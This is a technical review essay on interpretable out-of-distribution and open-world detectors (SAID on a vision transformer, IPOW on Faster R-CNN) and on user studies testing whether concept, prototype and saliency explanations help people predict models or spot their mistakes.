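SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection), from Karmacharya and colleagues, has the best evidence of any readable detector on a vision transformer. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at each of four layers of an already trained ViT-B/16, using only images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They number these layers 4, 7, 10 and 13, apparently counting the input as layer 1.

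For every class and layer, SAID stores the average of the SAE's feature activations over the training images. When a new image arrives, the transformer predicts a class $\hat c$ as usual. SAID then measures how closely the image's features $z_l$ match that class's average $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ at each layer, and takes the mean:

$$S=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{l}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{\hat c,l}\|}$$

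Suppose the last SAE has only three features, and the transformer labels both of these images "dog".

| Feature | Average dog | New dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Hooves | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The new dog's activations are half the usual size but in the same proportions, so its similarity is 1. The horse's similarity is 9 / (5 × 5) = 0.36. If the horse scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 at the earlier layers, its final score would be about 0.67, and a threshold of 0.7 would reject it.

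The cosine ignores how strong the activations are overall, unlike the maximum logit, which falls when all the familiar features are weak. Karmacharya and colleagues found that the cosine worked better than the other distance measures they tried, and suggest that the pattern of active features matters more than their strength. The example also assumes that the SAE has a feature for hooves. An SAE trained only on cats, dogs and cars would probably not have learned one, so SAID would have to detect the horse from its missing muzzle alone.

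SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4% across eight sets of unknown images, compared with 89.4% for Mahalanobis distance, the next-best method.

| Unknown images | SAID | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| NINCO | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| iNaturalist | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Textures | 95.3 | 89.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.6 | 93.8 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 98.2 | 93.4 |
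| COVID-19 medical images | 98.1 | 92.6 |

The lead averages 0.8 points over the first four sets, which are mostly photographs of objects and living things, and 5.3 points over the last four, which include images that a wildlife camera would rarely encounter, such as handwritten digits. On SSB-Hard, the hardest of the near unknowns, relative Mahalanobis distance had the same AUROC as SAID, and SAID's FPR95 of 83.8% was only a little better than guessing.

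On ResNet-50, SAID had the highest average AUROC at 89.6%, just above ViM's 89.3%, but on SSB-Hard it scored 64.3%, well below maximum logit's 72.5%.

Differences between the layers explain part of this pattern. Using all four layers improved AUROC on every test set over using only the last. Textures were easiest to separate at an earlier layer, and NINCO images at the final one. Early layers respond more to surface appearance, which is often enough to distinguish a striped pattern from an animal but not a fur seal from a sea lion.

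Sensitivity to appearance also causes false alarms for someone looking for unfamiliar animals, when SAID flags blurred or otherwise degraded pictures of known classes. Karmacharya and colleagues count these rejections as successes, and they report the best average on such images too.

### Do the feature names fit the image?

SAID's score uses the numbers in the SAE, not names for its features. Karmacharya and colleagues added the names afterwards by showing GPT-5.5 the images that activated each feature most strongly and asking for a one-sentence description. The examples in their prompt include "white and brown dogs" and "spiders on a spider web".

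They then tested whether the feature names suited new images. They took 200 images of known classes and 200 of unknown ones, found the three most active features at each layer, and asked GPT-5.5 whether each feature's name applied to the image. The names fitted known images more often than unknown ones, and the gap was wider in the later layers. The names also fitted a separate set of 200 known objects with a changed appearance less often than they fitted the ordinary known images.

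This suggests that the names could help a person notice an unfamiliar object. If the transformer classifies a horse as "dog" and its most active features are "white and brown dogs" and "floppy ears", a reviewer can see that something is wrong. But GPT-5.5 both wrote the names and judged them, so its judgments could easily miss mistakes or vague phrases in the names. The prompt's instruction to mark a name false only if it clearly did not describe the image also makes agreement more likely. Human judges who had not seen the training images would be a more independent check.

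The mix of test images is also a problem. Karmacharya and colleagues drew the unknown images evenly from all their collections, so only about a quarter came from SSB-Hard and NINCO. The name "white and brown dogs" clearly doesn't fit a handwritten digit, but a name such as "pointed ears and grey fur" would fit a wolf well.

### IPOW: a known object should have everything

*Knowing the Unknown* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IPOW, an open-world object detector that uses concepts in the decision itself. It draws boxes around both known and unknown objects. IPOW uses Faster R-CNN, an established detector, with a ResNet-50, so its results are not evidence about vision transformers.

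IPOW splits the features of each box into three parts. One part, the *discriminative concepts*, tells known classes apart. For every pair of known classes, a language model names the one visual attribute that best separates them, such as two legs versus four legs for "person" and "cat". A linear layer predicts the class from these concepts alone. Training also pushes the known classes towards the evenly spaced arrangement seen in neural collapse.

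*Shared concepts* are attributes that several known classes have in common, such as wheels for buses and cars. The language model lists the attributes each pair of classes shares, then identifies which other known classes have each attribute. Lv and colleagues use 100 of these concepts. To capture what the list leaves out, they add 50 unnamed ones that a sparse autoencoder learns.

*Background concepts*, which have no names, are the main directions in which the features of empty regions vary. If a box's features don't fit those directions, the box probably contains an object of some kind.

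Separating classes by their differences creates the familiar problem with horses. If "four legs" is what distinguishes a cat from a person, a four-legged horse looks like a cat. Lv and colleagues therefore add a rule that a known object should activate *all* of its class's shared concepts. If $s$ is the raw score for a class and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are its shared concept scores, the corrected score is

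$$s_{\text{known}}=s\times(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)^{\eta/n}$$

With an exponent factor $\eta$ of 1, the correction multiplies the raw score by the geometric mean of the concept scores. Suppose a cat and a horse both have a raw "cat" score of 0.8, and the class "cat" has four shared concepts. The cat scores 0.9 on all four, so its corrected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The horse scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a geometric mean of about 0.36 and a corrected score of about 0.29. An ordinary average would have given the horse a corrected score of 0.42, so the geometric mean penalises missing concepts more heavily. Lv and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.8 in their experiments, which makes the correction slightly milder and would give the cat 0.74 and the horse 0.35.

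The score for "unknown" combines evidence that the box contains an object with a lack of evidence for any known class:

$$s_{\text{unknown}}=\max(\text{shared},\text{background})\times(1-\text{best }s_{\text{known}})$$

The "shared" term is the box's highest score on any shared concept. If the first factor is 0.9 for both animals, the cat's unknown score is 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.25 and the horse's is 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64. The detector still labels the cat as a cat, but it labels the horse as an unknown object with two familiar attributes that a person can read.

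The rule is weak when a known object is partly hidden or an unknown object closely resembles a known one. A cat lying behind a cushion may score 0.1 on "four legs", which would lower its corrected score from 0.72 to about 0.42 even if the other three concepts stayed at 0.9. A wolf has nearly every attribute that dogs share with other animals, so the rule would do little to correct the label "dog". In one of the paper's examples, IPOW correctly marks a cow as unknown where an earlier detector labeled it a dog, but cows are easier than wolves to tell apart from dogs.

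### Three ways to count open-world errors

Researchers can evaluate an image classifier's familiarity score with a single AUROC. They use other measures for object detectors because a detector can also miss an object completely or draw a box around nothing.

*Unknown recall* is the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector finds and marks as unknown. A detector could raise it by covering every image with boxes marked "unknown", so Lv and colleagues allow at most 100 boxes per image.

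*Absolute open-set error* is the number of unknown objects that a detector labels as a known class. Because it is a count, it can only be compared between detectors tested on the same images.

*Wilderness impact*, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how much unknown objects reduce the precision of known labels:

$$\text{wilderness impact}=\frac{\text{precision without unknown objects}}{\text{precision with unknown objects}}-1$$

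Suppose a detector produces 100 known-class labels, of which 80 are correct. When the images also contain unknown objects, it produces five more known-class labels, all wrong. Precision falls from 80/100 to 80/105, and the wilderness impact is 0.05. Lower values are better for both wilderness impact and the error count.

In the first task of the main benchmark, the detector learns 20 everyday classes and has to treat another 60 as unknown. The table compares IPOW with three earlier detectors.

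| Detector | Unknown recall | Wilderness impact | Open-set errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandBox | 10.6% | 0.0240 | 4,498 |
| OrthogonalDet | 24.6% | 0.0299 | 4,148 |
| CROWD | 42.9% | 0.0380 | 3,823 |
| IPOW | 50.1% | 0.0369 | 3,648 |

IPOW found the most unknown objects, but only about half of the total. It made only 175 fewer open-set errors than CROWD, a difference of less than 5%.

The claim that IPOW reduces confusion between known and unknown objects needs qualifying, because RandBox and OrthogonalDet both had a lower wilderness impact. With IPOW, unknown objects add about 3.7 wrong labels for every 100 known-class labels, compared with 2.4 for RandBox, which also had the lowest wilderness impact in the next two tasks. Wilderness impact can rank detectors differently from a simple count of errors because it compares those errors with the number of known-class labels. RandBox might suit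 someone who mainly wants to trust known-class labels such as "cat", but IPOW is better for discovering new kinds of objects.

On a benchmark that puts broad groups such as animals and vehicles in separate tasks, IPOW's recall of unknown objects in the first task is 34.7%. Lv and colleagues expected a lower figure because a detector that has learned only some broad groups has fewer attributes to transfer to the rest. On aerial photographs, IPOW's recall was 19.9%, compared with 2.8% for their base detector.

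### What each kind of concept adds

Lv and colleagues built IPOW one component at a time. The second row of the table adds candidate boxes whose sizes and positions resemble those of known objects, a step that uses no concepts. Known-class accuracy is mean average precision, a standard detection score that rewards correct labels and well-placed boxes.

| Components so far | Unknown recall | Known-class accuracy | Open-set errors |
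|---|---|---|---|
| Base detector | 21.8% | 61.1 | 6,765 |
| + extra candidate boxes | 25.9% | 61.7 | 8,029 |
| + discriminative concepts | 23.3% | 62.4 | 6,778 |
| + shared concepts | 45.4% | 62.6 | 6,264 |
| + background concepts | 50.4% | 62.6 | 6,264 |
| + correction rule | 50.1% | 62.4 | 3,648 |

Discriminative concepts slightly improved performance on known classes but lowered recall on unknown objects, as expected, since they were chosen to separate known classes. Shared concepts raised unknown recall by 22.1 points, most of the total gain, and background concepts added another 5 points.

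Without the correction rule, IPOW made more open-set errors than any of the three earlier detectors in the comparison. The rule removed 42% of these errors with almost no effect on recall. Known-class accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so partly hidden known objects, such as a cat behind a cushion, were apparently not a serious problem on this benchmark.

Some other detectors get their attributes from models pretrained on huge collections of images and text. In *OW-VAP*, Xi et al. (2025) report that their detector, which does not rely on a language model's descriptions, achieves 13 points more unknown recall than earlier methods. Lv and colleagues leave such detectors out of their comparison because pretraining has probably included the supposedly unknown classes. Miller and colleagues had the same dispute with their critics over CLIP. Because of this problem, OW-VAP and IPOW can't simply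 be ranked against each other.

### Did readability cause any of the gains?

A detector can use readable features and work well for reasons unrelated to their readability. SAID is the clearest example because its score never uses the feature names, so replacing every name with a random phrase would leave its average AUROC at 92.4%.

The features themselves might still matter if the sparsity that makes them readable also makes unknown objects easier to detect, but the evidence for this is weak. Karmacharya and colleagues let 128 of 2,048 features be active at the two earlier layers and 384 at the two later ones, compared with eight of 32,000 in Fel and colleagues' SAE. Detection improved as they allowed more active features, levelling off at about 448. A description made up of hundreds of features is hard to read, so readability presumably got worse as detection improved over most of that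 range.

Using several layers may explain more of SAID's lead. When the team also gave the nearest-neighbour detector intermediate layers, that detector improved more than SAID did, although SAID still scored higher. One missing control is to compute SAID's cosine score from the transformer's raw activations at the same four layers. If the average stayed near 92.4%, the SAEs would be helping to explain the results without improving detection. A second control would replace each trained SAE with random directions, keeping the same number of features and the same limit on how many can be active.

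Xu and Xiang's comparison comes closer to an answer because it trains the same methods with and without attributes. But extra labels can help a network even if they mean nothing to people, as the "bird pizza" test showed. The equivalent test here would shuffle the attributes among the bird species, so that each species had as many as before but the wrong ones. If AUROC still rose by a point, the improvement would not be due to the descriptions of beaks and wings.

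IPOW's case is stronger because its shared concepts affect the decision, and removing them in the ablation has a large effect. However, the ablation removes the concepts along with their names, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the names. Fifty of the 150 shared concepts and all the background concepts are unnamed, and they help too. Lv and colleagues' best setting included those 50.

Two changes to IPOW would separate the possible causes of its gain. The first would replace the attribute phrases with nonsense but keep the table of which classes share which attributes. If recall stayed at about 50%, the wording would not matter, though the language model's knowledge that cats and dogs both have four legs still might. The second would also shuffle the table, so that the attribute originally called "four legs" belonged to cats, buses and bottles. If that lowered recall or increased open-set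 errors, the gain would depend on groupings that make sense to people.

Readable concepts might also have helped indirectly, by showing the engineers what to correct. Lv and colleagues say that their framework let them identify why unknown objects received known labels. The confused objects scored high on the discriminative concepts but low on the shared ones, and the correction rule uses that difference. This is a plausible explanation for a 42% reduction in errors, but the engineers could have seen the same pattern in a plot of two unnamed groups of features. Testing whether the names helped would require giving some engineers the concept names and others only numbers, then comparing the detectors each group produced.

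## Studies of whether explanations help people

Researchers who test explanations on people usually measure whether people can predict the model's answers, tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or do better with the model than either would alone. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. For example, someone who learns that a model calls every animal on snow a wolf might predict its answers well, but still not know which are right because they can't tell a wolf from a husky.

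If people classify 73% of images correctly alone and 80% with help from a model that is 80% accurate, they may just be copying its labels. To show that the explanation helped, researchers also need a group that saw only the label. Such tests are rare. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people.

### Concepts that people can edit

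Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottleneck models in two experiments with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, 342 people recruited online each classified ten photographs as Le Conte's sparrow or Savannah sparrow. The model used six concepts, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". It classified eight of each person's photographs correctly and two incorrectly.

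One group had no help, and another saw the model's label. A third group also saw the concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch those concepts on or off and see whether the label changed. The table gives the share of photographs that people classified correctly.

| Help | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
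| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

(The approximate figures follow from the other two columns, and rounding could shift them by up to five points.)

Both groups that saw concepts did better than the unaided group by a statistically significant margin. Neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the label, so the label may account for most of the gain. When the model was wrong, every kind of help seems to have made people less accurate. Those differences were not statistically significant, but they are consistent with people tending to follow the label.

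People were fairly good at spotting wrong concepts, changing 33% of those the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, and its advantage over the label alone was just statistically significant. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who edit may be more careful to begin with, but point out that the same exclusion made no difference in their other experiment.

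That experiment asked people to identify fraudulent emails, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure". When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Concepts can therefore help people resist a model's mistakes. In the bird experiment, they apparently didn't help unless people could edit them, and they may not have helped even then.

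The bird experiment also tested the concepts under favourable conditions. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, but photographs from a field camera may not show them all. There were also only two species, so anyone who doubted the label knew the answer had to be the other one. If a photograph had shown a third kind of sparrow, correcting a concept could only have changed the label from one wrong species to the other.

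Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested editable concepts with 12 doctors and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin photographs with help from a convolutional network that used clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The model diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly, and the clinicians, with its help, about 78.3%. All the clinicians had the model and its concepts, so the study can't show whether they would have done as well alone.

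Furby and colleagues found that clinicians agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they left the concepts unchanged, which the researchers interpret as over-trust. When clinicians edited concepts, they agreed with the model's original label 65.6% of the time, closer to the model's real accuracy. The researchers suggest that editing helped clinicians judge how far to trust the model, but the clinicians may equally have edited concepts because they already doubted the label.

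Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. The edits mostly made the concepts more accurate, but not the diagnoses, which suggests that the model weighted the concepts differently than the clinicians did.

### Explanations from vision transformers

*Keeping Parts Honest* includes one of the few user studies of vision transformers. The paper introduces IsoPartFormer, which is designed so that the image regions in its explanations still support its decision when the network processes them in isolation. Earlier part-based and prototype transformers lost most of their accuracy when they processed regions this way.

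In a pilot study, 33 participants looked at explanations of bird classifications from IsoPartFormer, two other part-based classifiers and a saliency method. With IsoPartFormer's explanations, they named the right species most often and predicted the model's answer most often. Their confidence also best distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The paper reports a significant difference from one competitor, PDiscoFormer. These results are encouraging, but a pilot this small can't establish that the explanations were better because they were more faithful.

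*Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (2025) presents a way to turn a pretrained vision transformer into a self-explaining classifier without further training. Its user study compared the new explanations with those of PIP-Net and KMEx. Participants tended to trust the models' answers even when those answers were wrong, as in older studies of convolutional networks.

Human tests of sparse autoencoders have been much narrower. Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people to study two features from an SAE trained on DINO's vectors for bird photographs. One feature responded to leafless branches and the other to water. Participants described each feature, then predicted whether its activation on ten new images would be low, medium or high. They took 25 minutes on average to finish both features. At that rate, one person would need about 6,700 hours to check the 32,000 features in Fel and colleagues'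 SAE, which probably explains why researchers so often use language models as judges.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covered more features by asking an easier question. Sixteen students spent about two hours each marking SAE features and neurons as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. A rating of interpretable shows that a student saw a pattern in the images, but not that it was the right pattern or that it would help the student decide anything.

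### Predicting the model's answer

The largest test of prediction is older and used convolutional networks. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online. Each participant studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with different images. Some saw relevance maps while studying, but nobody saw one during the test, so participants had to learn a rule rather than read the answer off the map.

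In the first of three tasks, a model distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. In the second, a model separated two families of plants by their leaves, which is hard for non-experts. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often people predicted the model's answer in the last round.

| Task | No map | Best of six maps |
|---|---|---|
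| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 62.6% |

Several maps helped significantly with the first two tasks, but none helped with the foxes. Another group saw maps of generally eye-catching areas, made without reference to the model. These gave no comparable benefit on huskies and wolves (61.4%), so the real maps helped because of what they showed, not just because they made people look harder.

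Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because a map shows where the model found its evidence but not what it found there. A highlight on snow is easy to interpret, but one on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the ear's width, colour or outline mattered. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. If they are right, maps should be least useful for near unknowns, whose distinguishing features are also subtle.

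They also compared each map's usefulness with its score on a deletion test. More faithful maps were not more useful, and some of the highest-scoring ones helped least. This seems to conflict with the pilot results in *Keeping Parts Honest*, though the two studies measured faithfulness differently.

People did much better at a similar task when they were shown prototypes. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) showed people an image with its ten best-matching prototypes, each marked with a class number and a relative confidence. People guessed ProtoPNet's answer correctly 96.0% of the time. For four similar models, they guessed correctly between 48.8% and 92.9% of the time.

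The high scores are less impressive because people could often find the answer by counting which class number came up most. The researchers also excluded images when ten prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the model's decision. For ProtoPool, the model with the lowest score, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of decisions.

### Do the matched parts look alike?

A more basic requirement for a prototype network is that people can see the resemblance it is supposed to have found. Davoodi and colleagues tested this for six prototype networks and one method that extracts concepts without labels. All seven used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on images of birds, cars, cats and dogs.

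The researchers first asked people whether each prototype marked a sensible part of the object. People said yes for 95.2% of the prototypes from TesNet, the best model, and 65.5% of those from ProtoPNet. But they judged that a prototype and its matched region showed similar things in only 43.0% of cases for TesNet and 40.4% for ProtoPNet, and every other method scored lower.

These percentages may be slightly too low. People saw two matches at a time and could choose either, both or neither, so someone may have passed over an acceptable match because the other was better. Even so, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap. People's ratings of ProtoTree's matches had a correlation of just 0.06 with the model's own similarity scores.

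A person might take a poor match as a warning that an object is unfamiliar. If most matches for known birds already look poor, a poor match for an unknown bird won't stand out.

### Accepting wrong answers

Kim and colleagues ran 19 small studies with 950 participants in total. They tested four kinds of explanation, all from models without transformers: Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The results below are for birds.

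| Explanation | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong answers with every method. With Grad-CAM, they believed wrong answers almost as often as right ones. The study doesn't show that the explanations caused this belief, because it had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the researchers had hidden the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

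In another task, people saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which species the model had chosen, they answered correctly in 53.6% of the cases where the model was wrong, so the maps were more useful for identifying the model's answer than for judging whether it was right.

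*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024) compared AI assistance with and without explanations for a medical decision. Participants agreed with 77% of the system's wrong predictions when they saw no explanation and 92% when they saw which features had mattered most, a significant increase. The system was right 80% of the time, but people using it were right only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations.

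Examples can have a similar effect. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged a network's mistakes on handwritten digits. The mistakes seemed "less incorrect" to people who saw similar training images than to those who didn't.

The form of the explanation can also make people more sceptical. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compared several kinds of explanation on 709 people, using models built on ResNet-50. One model showed the training images most similar to the new image as a whole. Another, CHM-Corr, also marked five pairs of matching regions, such as two beaks. People saw the label, the model's confidence and the explanation, then decided whether the label was right. For birds, half the labels were wrong.

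| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 41% |
| Similar whole images | about 96% | 33% |
| Matching regions (CHM-Corr) | 86% | 53% |

Seeing similar whole images made people trust the model's label more, whether or not it was right. This is unsurprising, since the model picks images that resemble the new one even when it picks the wrong species. Seeing the matching regions made people more sceptical and improved their average accuracy from 65.5% to 69.7%. In one case, both models mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw similar whole images accepted the label, and all three who saw matching regions rejected it.

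But the researchers chose the images so that half the labels were wrong, whereas these models are right roughly 85% of the time. If a model labelled 1,000 birds and got 850 right, people without explanations would judge about 826 labels correctly at the rates in the table. People with matching regions would judge about 811 correctly, because they would reject more of the right labels. Accepting every label would give 850 correct judgements. The matching regions would be worth having only if the model were wrong about a quarter of the time or more. That could happen at a site with many unlisted species, assuming people responded to unknown birds as they did to mislabelled ones.

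On ImageNet's more familiar objects, by contrast, people without explanations were right 81.6% of the time, more often than any group with them. Each group judged a different set of images and errors, so some of the difference may come from the images.

Nguyen and colleagues also assigned the images the models were most confident about to the models and the rest to people. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy from 85.8% for the models alone to 87.9%, but on birds there was almost no gain. The ImageNet gain was about as large for the model without explanations as for the best model with them, so it seems to have come from dividing the work.

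### Who takes part, and what they see

Most of these participants were members of the public doing short tasks for pay. Kim and colleagues describe their set-up as far from real use, and their studies took about 7 to 14 minutes on average. A biologist who checks camera-trap images every week knows the local animals and would have time to learn how a model tends to behave. Furby and colleagues saw signs of such learning even within ten photographs, as clinicians edited fewer concepts after the first few photographs.

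Researchers also remove careless participants, which is sensible but may make the results look better than they would be in practice. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 recruits for their bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the page. People who review thousands of nearly identical pictures at work may be no more attentive than the participants who were excluded.

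People's opinions of an explanation can differ from how well they use it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, with the higher figure for riskier uses, even though the explanations had barely helped them identify mistakes. In Bogani and colleagues' bird experiment, people who edited concepts were more accurate than those who saw only labels, but gave lower ratings of the model's ability to outperform a novice. They had presumably seen more of its errors, so lower trust can be a sign that an explanation is working.

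Results also depend on how researchers display an explanation. ProtoPNet normally draws a rectangle around the region it matched. Davoodi and colleagues found cases where the rectangle included the bird although the strongest match was in the background, so they outlined the matched area itself. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues left out most of ProtoPNet's technical details. They also simplified ProtoTree's decision tree by showing people the model's earlier choices and asking them to make only the last two. Colin and colleagues object that this hides a real drawback of complicated explanations. Both choices are defensible, but a good result with a simplified display is weak evidence about the full explanation.

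### When the object isn't on the list

All of these errors were confusions between known classes. There seems to be no published study in which people see an unknown object labeled as a known class, with an explanation that makes the label look plausible.

The closest study is probably *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* (2019), which tested explanations of why an image was new. People looked at 20 images from ten classes and said whether each showed something new. Some also saw each image separated into "known content" and "new content". Every image that they were more likely to call new with this help showed an unusual example of a class that had already appeared. The explanations therefore drew attention to new appearances, which could cause more false alarms for someone looking for new *classes*. Because the system explained why an image was new, participants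 also did not have to overcome a misleading label.

People can be very good at spotting images from outside a known set of classes without help from a model or an explanation. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports a human AUROC of 95.9% for separating CIFAR-10's ten classes from the hundred in CIFAR-100. These classes are everyday objects, so anyone who knows the ten can see that a chair isn't one of them. Explanations can help more when people can't name the object themselves, as with an unfamiliar bird.

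A direct test could train a vision transformer on a hundred bird species and hold out others as unknowns, some similar to the known species and some very different. Participants would have reference photographs of the known species and see a mixture of correctly labelled birds, mislabelled birds and unknown ones. For each bird, they could accept the label, choose another species or answer "not on the list". The unknown birds should be ones that an ordinary detector had accepted as known, because in practice the detector would already have flagged the rest.

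One group would see only the label, and another the label with its explanation. A third would see the label with a familiarity score, such as the maximum logit, to check whether a single number works as well. A fourth would see the label with an explanation taken from a different bird with the same label. If people accepted the label equally often with the real explanation and the borrowed one, they would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

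The researchers would have to count how often people reject correct labels as well as how often they reject labels on unknown birds. Suppose people who see only the label reject it for 40% of unknown birds and 10% of correctly labelled known ones, while people who also see an explanation reject it for 60% and 30%. If the two kinds of bird are equally common, both groups judge 65% of them correctly, so the explanations have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two kinds apart.

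The same experiment could compare two displays of one explanation. For a pyrrhuloxia labelled "cardinal", the usual display would start with the strongest match, the crest. The other would start with the missing feature, the cardinal's black face. If only the second display helped people reject the label, the explanation already contained the evidence they needed, and engineers could fix the problem by changing the display.
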